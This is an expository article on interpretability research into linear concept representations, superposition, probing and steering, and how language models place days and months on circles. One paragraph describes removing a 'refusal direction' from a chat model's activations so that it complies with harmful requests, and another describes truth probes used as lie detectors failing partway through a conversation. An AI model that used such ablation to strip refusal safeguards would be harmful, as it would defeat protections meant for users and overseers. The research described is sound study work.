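# Linear concept representations in language models and the circular representation of days and months

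## What the linear hypothesis and the superposition account say

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a conjecture about neural networks, a language model's internal state is a sum of contributions from the concepts present in the text, each along its own fixed direction. According to the superposition account, a model can represent more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, provided that the directions overlap only a little and few concepts are present at once. Many of the tools of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, rely on these two ideas.

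The names of days and months are a difficult case for the linear representation hypothesis, because language models place them in order around a circle, and a circle does not fit on a line. How difficult depends on the form of the hypothesis, and the literature has often conflated its several forms. That literature is mostly recent. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

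### Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers; larger models have dozens of layers and activations of several thousand numbers. The model uses the final activation to score every possible next token.

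A list of numbers is also a point in space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. Most of the examples below use lists of two numbers. A direction is a fixed arrow in this space, and the inner product measures how far an activation extends along it. To compute the inner product, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. For example, the inner product of (3, 1) and (2, −1) is 6 − 1 = 5. When the inner product is zero, as for (1, 0) and (0, 1), the arrows are at right angles, or orthogonal.

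A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as whether a review is favourable. Researchers usually look for a feature by training a probe, a simple function that predicts the property from the activation. Suppose two favourable reviews give the activations (2, 1) and (3, −1), and two hostile ones give (−2, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe with weights (1, 0) outputs 2, 3, −2 and −1, so the sign of its output separates the favourable reviews from the hostile ones.

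Principal components, unlike probes, don't require labels. They are the orthogonal directions along which a set of activations varies most, in descending order. For the points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the first principal component is the rising diagonal, which accounts for 90% of the variation, and the second is the falling diagonal, which accounts for the rest. A direction of large variation may not mean anything, but researchers often first notice a shape by plotting the first two or three components.

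A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. With the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), it could rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. Training penalises using many directions, so the autoencoder uses only the third. Like real dictionaries, this one has more directions than the space has dimensions. After training, a researcher inspects the texts that activate each direction and tries to name what they share.

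### Four claims under one name

At least four separate claims travel as "the linear representation hypothesis". Write h for an activation.

1. Activations are sums: h = c₁ + c₂ + …, with one contribution per feature.
2. Each contribution lies along one direction: cᵢ = xᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is a fixed vector and the number xᵢ is the feature's value.
3. A linear function reads each feature: some vector has an inner product with h that returns xᵢ, or close to it.
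4. Moving h along the feature's direction changes the model's behaviour in the matching way.

The definition that most later work cites joins claims 1 and 2. It comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard. The paper calls a representation linear if its features correspond to directions and the activation is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …. The features may be very complicated functions of the text, and only the step from features to activation has to be linear. Among the paper's reasons for expecting linear representations are that most of a network's computation consists of linear maps and that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. The paper also notes that linearity "depends on what you consider to be the features". This matters for calendar words because a weekday could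 count as one feature with seven values or as seven features that are each on or off.

One of these claims can hold while another fails. Suppose a feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3, and a model stores them at (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The probe (1, 0) reads the value without error, so claim 3 holds, but the points lie on a curve, so claim 2 fails. An experimenter who moved the activation from (1, 1) along (1, 0) would reach (2, 1), a point the model never uses, and could not predict what the model would do there. A circle in a plane violates claim 2 in a different way but is compatible with claim 1, since the plane's contribution can still add to the rest of the activation.

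Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, formalise the hypothesis as little more than claim 1, that each concept has a vector and the activation is the sum of these vectors. A plain sum ignores order, so the sequence 2, 1, 7 gets the same activation as 2, 7, 1. Treating "1 in second place" as a concept in its own right fixes this, but the number of concepts then grows very quickly, and "1 in second place" is no longer related to "1 in third place". Zhang and McCoy prefer a scheme that combines a vector for the content with a vector for the position.

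Lee and colleagues sort the versions of the linear hypothesis by scope and by kind of evidence. For scope, they use Smith's 2024 distinction between the strong hypothesis, that all features a network uses lie along directions, and the weak hypothesis, that some do. One good counterexample would refute the strong version, and the survey lists the circle of days among the candidates. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis at all.

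They distinguish evidence that a representation has formed from evidence that the model uses it. A probe can show that a property has become linearly readable at some layer, but showing that later layers rely on it requires intervening on the activation and observing the output. They propose tying every claim to a particular model, layer, feature and set of test inputs, and stating whether it concerns formation or use. This detail matters because results can vary widely between test sets. Vector arithmetic on GloVe, an older set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the problems on one analogy test but under 30% on a larger one.

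Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and call the hypothesis "a family of claims". They start from the fact that the coordinates of an activation are partly arbitrary. Suppose we double the first coordinate everywhere and adjust the rest of the network so that its outputs stay the same. The first coordinate of a steering vector, which we add to activations, has to double too, so (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). A probe that was also (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings as before. It gave 3 + 4 = 7 for the activation (3, 4), and it now gives 0.5 × 6 + 4 = 7 for (6, 4). Because the two vectors change differently, a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Finding one therefore does not amount to finding the other.

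Yao and colleagues also deny that "linear" has to mean "one-dimensional". A linear change of coordinates maps planes to planes and lines to lines, so a feature that occupies a plane can also count as linear. On that reading, the circle of days is evidence against claim 2 but not against a broader linear hypothesis. Part of the dispute over circles is therefore about what "linear" means, and the rest is about how models use the plane.

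### Storing a feature and reading it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates claims 2 and 3 most clearly. Let zᵢ be the value of feature i for a given text. Linear representation means that there are representation vectors aᵢ such that the activation f equals z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, or f = Az, where the columns of the matrix A are the representation vectors. Linear accessibility means that an outside observer or the model's next layer can estimate each zᵢ by taking an inner product with the activation. Specifically, there are probe vectors bᵢ such that the inner product of bᵢ with the activation differs from zᵢ by less than some tolerance ε for every text in a specified set.

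Their illustration uses two features, "cat" and "happy". For example, suppose the representation vector for cat is (1, 0) and the one for happy is (0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 0.6, so they are far from orthogonal. A text that is happy and contains no cat has the activation (0.6, 0.8). Reading it along the cat direction gives 0.6, although the correct value is 0. The probe (1, −0.75) instead gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 on the happy vector and 1 on the cat vector. The matching probe for happy is (0, 1.25). A text with both features has the activation (1.6, 0.8), and each probe returns exactly 1.

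Garg and colleagues define interference as the inner product between one feature's probe vector and another feature's representation vector. Interference inflates the reading when positive and deflates it when negative. Accurate reading requires each probe to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but those vectors need not be orthogonal to each other. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction and every probe is almost orthogonal to its own feature's representation vector, yet the readings are still accurate. Requiring all the vectors to have length close to 1 rules out such cases. Sparse autoencoders learn one set of vectors for reading and another for rebuilding, and people have asked which set holds the "true" feature directions. On this analysis, each feature has one direction in each set.

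Linear probes can read two features in two dimensions perfectly unless the features' representation vectors are parallel. When there are more features than dimensions, no set of linear probes can read every feature perfectly for every combination of values. If several features can be active at once, reading them all with linear probes takes more dimensions than storing them so that some method, linear or not, can recover them.

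### Superposition

If directions had to be exactly orthogonal, GPT-2 small could keep at most 768 one-dimensional features separate at any layer. Language models appear to track far more. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a large model recalling facts about so many little-known people that those people probably outnumber its neurons. They explain this by superposition, which two mathematical results make plausible. The first is that the number of almost orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. The second, from a branch of signal processing called compressed sensing, is that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if most entries in the long list are zero.

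Superposition requires more features than dimensions. It is easily confused with polysemanticity, the observation that single neurons (roughly, single coordinates of an activation) often respond to unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that fire on both "poetry" and "dice". Superposition would produce such neurons, but so would a rotation. For example, two features stored along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) each affect both coordinates, but they are orthogonal and there are no more features than dimensions.

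Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n feature values. A matrix W compresses this list into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The network then computes an approximation of the input, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The entries of Wᵀh are the inner products of h with each feature's direction, b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases, and ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves other values unchanged. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, weighted by the importance of each feature.

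The inputs reflect three assumptions about real data. Features are sparse, so each is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. There are more features than dimensions. Features also differ in importance, although many of the experiments treat them as equally important.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three features can lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, at w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has an inner product of −0.5.

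If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The negative readings are interference, which ReLU sets to zero, so the output is 1, 0, 0, matching the input exactly. The same happens for any other value, and for either of the other features alone. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

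When the first two features are active together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the output is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the network recovers both features at half strength. If all three are active at full value, the arrows cancel, the activation is (0, 0), and the network recovers none of them.

Whether the triangle is the best arrangement depends on how often such collisions occur. Suppose each feature is independently on (value 1) with probability p and off (value 0) otherwise. The network has two other sensible options. It can give two features a dimension each and drop the third, always outputting that feature's average value. Or it can give one feature its own dimension and represent the other two as opposite directions along the second dimension. With no biases on the stored features, the average squared errors for the three arrangements are as follows.

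| Arrangement | Average error | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features stored, one dropped | p(1 − p) | 0.048 | 0.25 |
| One alone, two as an opposite pair | 2p² | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Triangle | 1.5p² + 1.5p³ | 0.004 | 0.56 |

When features are rare, the triangle gives the lower error, and dropping a feature gives about twelve times as much. When each feature is on half the time, dropping one gives the lowest error. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, though the exact figure depends on the simplifications.

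The triangle has a lower error than dropping a feature only because ReLU sets negative readings to zero. Without ReLU, a reading of −0.5 is as bad an error as +0.5. For inputs with a single active feature, the triangle would then have an average error of 0.5, against 0.33 for dropping a feature, and shortening the arrows could at best reduce its error to 0.33. Elhage and colleagues derive the general rule from earlier results on purely linear networks, which never benefit from representing more features than they have dimensions. With ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, which is why training pushes the directions in their networks apart until the inner products turn negative.

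### Pairs, polygons and what the toy models assumed

The trained networks behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. When five features of unequal importance had to fit in two dimensions and were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

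Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their inner product is about +0.31, and ReLU does not remove this positive interference. A negative bias can cancel the false signal, but it also weakens the true one, so the trained networks compensate with longer arrows. Even with a bias that makes a full-strength feature come out exactly right, a half-strength feature comes out at about 0.28 instead of 0.5.

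In a larger experiment with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received. The fractions clustered at values that correspond to regular figures: 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/3 for a triangle, 3/4 for a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon. Opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. The 30-dimensional space had in effect split into small orthogonal subspaces, each containing one simple figure, and features in different subspaces did not interfere with each other.

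Other groups quickly reproduced the main experiments, and the model has become a standard test case. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), for example, uses it to test a method for decomposing networks, because the correct decomposition is known. But the geometric shapes are sensitive to the details of training and setup. To get clean shapes in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the best run. When one of the five features was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the work, found that the boundaries between storing and dropping a feature look quite different under other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues called the geometry almost "too elegant to be true". They expected superposition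 to occur in real networks but were much less sure that the polygons would.

Later work on the same model at a larger scale supports that caution. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained it with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features got a direction of ordinary length and the others got one of almost zero length, even though all the features were alike. The share of stored features grew with the width until every feature had a direction. An approximation that contains no polygons and treats the overlaps between directions as random noise predicted both the number of stored features and the error well. Regular figures appear when there are few dimensions and few active features, which is not the case for an activation in a language model.

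The regular figures, and the results of Guo and colleagues, come from experiments in which features are active independently of one another. When Elhage and colleagues tried features that always or never occur together, the arrangements changed. Weekdays are not independent, since a token that means Monday does not also mean Tuesday, and their names appear in the same kinds of sentence.

It is risky to treat the circle of days as an example of the toy model's polygons. Identical, independent features are interchangeable, so any of them can sit at any corner of a pentagon with the same error, and nothing in the model places Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. The model also does not predict the number of corners. Elhage and colleagues note that their networks do not arrange even six independent features as a hexagon in two dimensions, let alone seven or twelve around a ring.

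## Evidence that concepts are stored as single directions

The first evidence came from word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the step from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" is close to the step from "king" to "queen". Adding "woman" minus "man" to "king" therefore gives a point near "queen", as if a single direction represented the difference in gender. GloVe's two very different analogy scores show that this arithmetic works much better for some relations than for others.

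Activations in a language model depend on context, so researchers turned to probes. An early test used a small model trained on Othello move sequences. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for the colour of the stone on each square reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, which suggested a nonlinear code. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes to tell "my" stones from "your" stones, and accuracy rose to 99%. The players alternate, so a stone's colour depends both on who owns it and on whose turn it is. If a model stores those two facts along two directions, each with the value +1 or −1, colour is their product, which a linear probe can't compute. A linear probe can therefore fail because researchers trained it on the wrong feature, even when the model stores the underlying facts linearly.

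### Places, dates and truth

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied quantities rather than either-or properties. They ran 39,585 place names through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. A linear regression then predicted latitude and longitude from the activation. They did the same for the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines.

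On names not used to fit them, the linear probes for the largest model (70 billion parameters) explained 91% of the variance in location worldwide, 84% in death years and 75% in headline dates, but only 36% in location within New York City. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the worldwide figure only to 93%, so a nonlinear probe was barely more accurate.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection themselves, which is that the model might only have one direction per country, active for places in that country. A probe could multiply each country's direction by the country's latitude and add up the results. This would put every place at the centre of its country, and the map would come from the probe's training labels instead of the model. To test this, they refitted the probes with one country left out at a time and measured the share of other places whose predicted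 locations were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. The share rose from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probes got the relative position of the missing countries right but not the absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

Truth is the best-studied binary property. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded Llama-2's activations at the end of simple statements about cities, numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. One of their probes is just the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish statements as true or false with over 95% accuracy. The probes were not simply detecting probable text, since probes for probable text did worse than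 chance on some datasets of negated statements. For example, "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the statement false.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models trained only to predict text learn to separate true from false because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so recognising them helps with later predictions. Training a one-layer model on data with this property was enough to produce a linear separation. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false.

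### From reading to steering

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model a false Spanish statement, shifted its activations along a probe's direction and had it label the statement true or false. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect and 1 means the model labels the false statement true as confidently as it does true statements. Among probes trained on statements about cities, the difference-of-averages probe scored 0.77. A probe fitted by logistic regression, a standard classification method, scored 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

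This can happen because the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction that stores it. Like the probe for "cat" in the earlier example, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel interference from other features, which improves reading but makes steering less effective.

Successful steering also doesn't show which concept a direction represents. Marks and Tegmark built another direction from text unrelated to truth, by subtracting the average activation for improbable endings from the average for probable ones. Steering with this direction scored 0.70. Truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated among the Spanish statements, so the intervention could have worked by changing either one.

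Refusal is the best-known case of steering with a single vector. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues subtracted a chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing the activation's component along it made the model comply with harmful ones. Yao and colleagues point out that these are different operations. Adding the vector depends on its length, while removing the component depends only on the line the vector lies on, so the two results support slightly different claims about "the refusal direction". Researchers have found similar directions for the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 small and other models, with the strongest effects in the middle layers.

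### A formal account for concepts with two values

So far, "direction" has meant a difference between words, a probe or a steering vector. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out when the three agree. Their account covers a language model's last step, which compares the final activation λ with a fixed output vector γ for each word. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ·γ), where · is the inner product.

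They consider only concepts with two values, and they define a concept by pairs of words that differ in nothing else, such as king and queen or man and woman. The concept has a direction g if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all the other differences are positive multiples of g. It follows that g is a linear probe:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king) = a(λ·g),

where a is a positive number that depends on the pair.

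Steering adds a vector s to λ, which changes the logarithm by a(s·g), so s needs a positive inner product with g. It should also be orthogonal to the directions of concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as English versus French. Suppose the direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for French is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the activation would raise the gender score by 1 but also the French score by 0.6, while adding (1, −0.75) raises the gender score by the same amount and leaves the French score unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, multiplying g by the inverse of the output vectors' covariance matrix gives a suitable s. This is equivalent to choosing a new inner product under which independent concepts are orthogonal.

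"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether concepts are stored as single directions in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. It covered 27 concepts, including gender, plurals, verb forms and translation between languages. For each word pair, it estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the omitted pair pointed the same way. The omitted pairs matched the direction much more closely than random pairs did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. In a steering example, the most likely word after "Long live the" was "king" without steering and "queen" at a steering strength of 0.2. At 0.4, "king" was no longer among the top five.

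The orthogonality that Park and colleagues report is weaker evidence than the steering. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, this orthogonality occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. Lee and colleagues note that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal anyway. They also stress that the theory applies only to the last layer, whereas probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Nobody has explained this mismatch yet.

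Later work relaxed some of the restrictions. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) estimates directions from differences between activations, so it doesn't need pairs of single-token words. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) covers concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. It represents a concept with many values as a polytope, which generalizes a polygon to any number of dimensions, and tests the theory on more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and Llama-3 models.

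Neither version of the theory determines what shape the weekdays form. In the two-valued account, Monday versus Tuesday and Monday versus Wednesday would be two concepts, but they cannot vary independently, so the theory does not require their directions to be orthogonal. The polytope account allows the weekdays to be seven points around a circle or seven points in six dimensions that are all equally far from each other, because both sets are the corners of a polytope.

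### Where single directions break down

A direction can depend heavily on the layer and the context. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They had probably learned to detect something like whether the city and the country belong together. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

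An earlier study concluded from layer 12 of the model that truth takes up two dimensions, one for truth in general and one that reverses for negated statements. Poulis and colleagues found that the second dominates in early layers and fades later, so the two-dimensional representation appears to be temporary. For arithmetic, and for statements that required counting cities in a list, truth became readable only in later layers. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the directions.

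In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to identify factual answers in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They then replayed conversations in which the model claims to be conscious or describes the spiritual power of chakras. The probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic it scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Steering along the same direction could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

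This is a serious problem for using such a probe as a lie detector, but less clearly one for the linear hypothesis. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0% after the conversation, so the direction may track what the model's current role would assert. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They saw much smaller changes when similar content appeared in an explicitly fictional story.

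Steering is also unreliable from one input to the next. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), the vectors moved behaviour the intended way on average, but 29% to 43% of samples moved the opposite way, and about half did on the six least steerable datasets. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets on an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector was the average of many differences between activations with and without the behaviour. Steering worked better when those differences pointed the same way and when the two groups of activations separated cleanly along the vector. Braun concludes that a straight line is often a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour.

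That is plausible, but the differences would also point in different directions if the model had no single representation of the behaviour, or if the training examples mixed several behaviours. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) favours an explanation like the first. In its most common failure, which made up 30% to 90% of cases depending on the kind of concept, the activation pointed away from the steering direction. The paper attributes this to the model not encoding the concept for that prompt. A failed straight-line intervention is therefore not evidence of a curve, and steering along a curve is a better test.

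### Reading "Monday" from a line or a circle

The experiments on truth, gender and refusal treated each as having two values. Two averages always lie on a straight line, so these experiments cannot reveal curvature, however well the direction generalises. Latitudes and dates have many values, but a good linear probe shows only that a linear function can recover them, which is possible even when their representations lie on a curve.

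A readout that picks out one day of the week does not settle whether the model stores that day as its own direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found groups of dictionary elements that fire on the names of days or months in sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An element that fires only on "Monday", or a probe that picks out Monday, could reflect either a separate Monday direction or a position on a circle. Suppose the days lie at equal angles around a circle of radius 1, and we read the activation along the arrow from the centre to Monday. The table compares this with seven orthogonal directions.

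| Day | Seven directions | Circle | Circle, after a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 0 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Thursday, Friday | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |

For the last column, we subtract 0.62, set negative results to zero and rescale. A sparse autoencoder similarly takes an inner product, adds an offset and applies ReLU. A probe that classifies also compares its reading with a threshold. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines having an attribute as exceeding a threshold along a direction. The seven days form a heptagon on the circle, and a straight line can separate any corner of a heptagon from the other six, so a direction and a threshold can pick out each day.

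Training encourages autoencoders to split a circle among several dictionary elements. Two elements can span the circle's plane, but most points then need both at once. As Engels and colleagues argue, the penalty on active elements favours a larger set that points to different parts of the circle, so that each point needs only one. The dictionary could then contain a separate element for Monday even though the model represents all seven days with a single two-dimensional feature.

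Dropping the threshold helps distinguish a circle from seven separate directions only in principle. If the days were evenly spaced on an exact circle, the best linear function for "is it Monday?" would output 0.43 for Monday and 0.32 for Tuesday and Sunday, and account for only a third of the variance. If each day had its own direction, the function would account for all the variance. But real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the average activations for the seven days won't lie exactly in a plane. Even slight deviations can let a linear function fit all seven averages perfectly.

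A probe can also find a circle that the model doesn't use. If a model stored the days along seven orthogonal directions, a probe trained to output positions on a circle would succeed, just as country directions could produce a map, and it would succeed equally well with the days in alphabetical order. Leaving Thursday out of the training data, as Gurnee and Tegmark left out countries, would be more informative. A probe fitted to the other six days should place Thursday between Wednesday and Friday if the model uses a circle, and near the centre if it uses seven separate directions.

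## How circles for days and months were found, and what they contradict

Engels and colleagues wanted a way to search a language model for features that need more than one dimension, without guessing the features in advance. The days of the week and the months of the year were among the few results they could interpret.

Researchers had already found circles in simpler settings. Small networks trained only on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count restarts after 12, learn to place the numbers around circles. In 2023 Adam Yedidia noticed that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark each token's position in the text form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. But those vectors are the same whatever the text is about, and Engels and colleagues were looking for concepts that come from the text itself.

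### When two dimensions are really two features

A model that represents latitude and longitude needs two dimensions, but these may be two separate one-dimensional features. The search for multi-dimensional features therefore needed a definition that excludes such pairs.

Engels and colleagues define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns a list of d numbers to some inputs and is inactive on the rest. Applied to a large body of text, the function gives a cloud of points with a probability distribution p. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits each list into two shorter lists, a and b, that meet one of two conditions:

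- Separable: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so knowing a gives no information about b.
- Mixture: p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), where w lies between 0 and 1 and the two terms never overlap. The symbol δ(b) means that b is exactly zero. A share w of the points therefore lies in a space of lower dimension, such as a line in a plane, and the other points lie outside it.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. The paper gives latitude and longitude as an example of a separable feature. Its example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and only one breed is active at a time.

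An ordered ring can be reducible. For example, the four seasons could be placed at the corners of a square, with spring at (1, 1), summer at (−1, 1), autumn at (−1, −1) and winter at (1, −1). If all four are equally common, the two coordinates are independent, and the ring is two yes-or-no features. The first separates winter and spring from summer and autumn, and the second separates spring and summer from autumn and winter. A ring of seven equally common days can't be split this way, because independent coordinates would put the points on a rectangular grid, and seven points can form a grid only if they all lie on one line.

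Whether a feature is reducible depends on the text as well as the model, so a feature of the same model could be reducible on one collection of texts and irreducible on another. Even latitude and longitude are not quite independent for real places, since a city at 150° east has a good chance of being in Australia and therefore south of the equator.

### Scoring a heptagon

Taken literally, the mixture condition makes even a perfect ring of seven weekdays reducible. If the days are seven equally likely points at the corners of a regular heptagon, the coordinates can be rotated and shifted so that the line through Monday and Tuesday becomes the first axis. Then b is zero for those two points and nonzero for the other five, which is a mixture with w = 2/7. A line through only one point also gives a mixture, so every finite set of points meets the condition.

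In real activations, each day forms a small cloud of points rather than a single point because the surrounding text varies, and typically no line contains a positive share of a cloud. But dog breeds also form clouds, so the definition would then make the opposite error and no longer count them as a mixture. Engels and colleagues note only that real data may not satisfy the two conditions precisely, and they replace both with measures of how nearly each is met. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), a later study of the weekday ring, cautions that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because the concept has discrete values.

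The mixture index is

M(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] ).

In a plane, v and c define the line v·f + c = 0. If v has length 1, |v·f + c| is a point's distance from the line, and the square root is the points' typical distance from it. The index is the largest share of points that can lie in a narrow strip around a single line. In higher dimensions, a plane or higher-dimensional flat space replaces the line. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the strip extends a tenth of the typical distance on each side.

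For a heptagon of radius 1, the days' typical distance from the line through Monday and Tuesday is 1.15, so the strip extends 0.11 to each side of that line. It contains Monday and Tuesday, while the next nearest days, Sunday and Wednesday, are 0.68 away. No other strip contains more days, because including three would require an ε above 0.17. The index is therefore 2/7, or 0.29.

A one-hot code gives each day its own orthogonal direction, so Monday is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. If v is Monday's direction and c is zero, v·f is 1 for Monday and 0 for the other six days, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86. It can't be higher, because the values of v·f + c can't all be much closer to zero than their typical distance from it. For twelve months, the one-hot code gives 0.92, while the ring gives 0.25 because a strip can contain three neighbouring months.

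These figures assume that all days are equally common. If Sunday made up 30% of the day names in a text and Saturday 25%, the line through those two would include 55% of the points, although the ring would have the same shape. The index also has no natural cut-off. In tests on artificial distributions, Engels and colleagues took an index of 18% as a sign that one distribution was not a mixture, and 26% as a sign that another was. By that standard, a perfect heptagon, at 29%, would count as a mixture. The index is more useful for comparing groups of activations than for judging any one group.

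The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b under any rotation:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a reveals about b. For the square of seasons, the right rotation reduces it to zero. On a heptagon, most rotations give every day a different first coordinate, a, so a identifies the day and the mutual information is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. It is lowest when the first axis points at a day, such as Monday. Tuesday and Sunday then share a value of a, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. But a still reveals 1.95 bits about b, so the heptagon is far from separable. For real activations, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid.

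### Searching a dictionary for groups

The search starts from a trained sparse autoencoder. Engels and colleagues used an existing one for layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with about 25,000 dictionary elements. For Mistral 7B, they used over a billion tokens to train their own, each with 65,536 elements, on layers 8, 16 and 24 of the model's 32.

The procedure first groups the autoencoder's dictionary elements by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. If the autoencoder has covered a circle with many elements, as its training encourages, neighbouring elements will be similar. For Mistral, the procedure links each element to its two nearest neighbours, drops links with a similarity below 0.5 and treats each connected group as a cluster.

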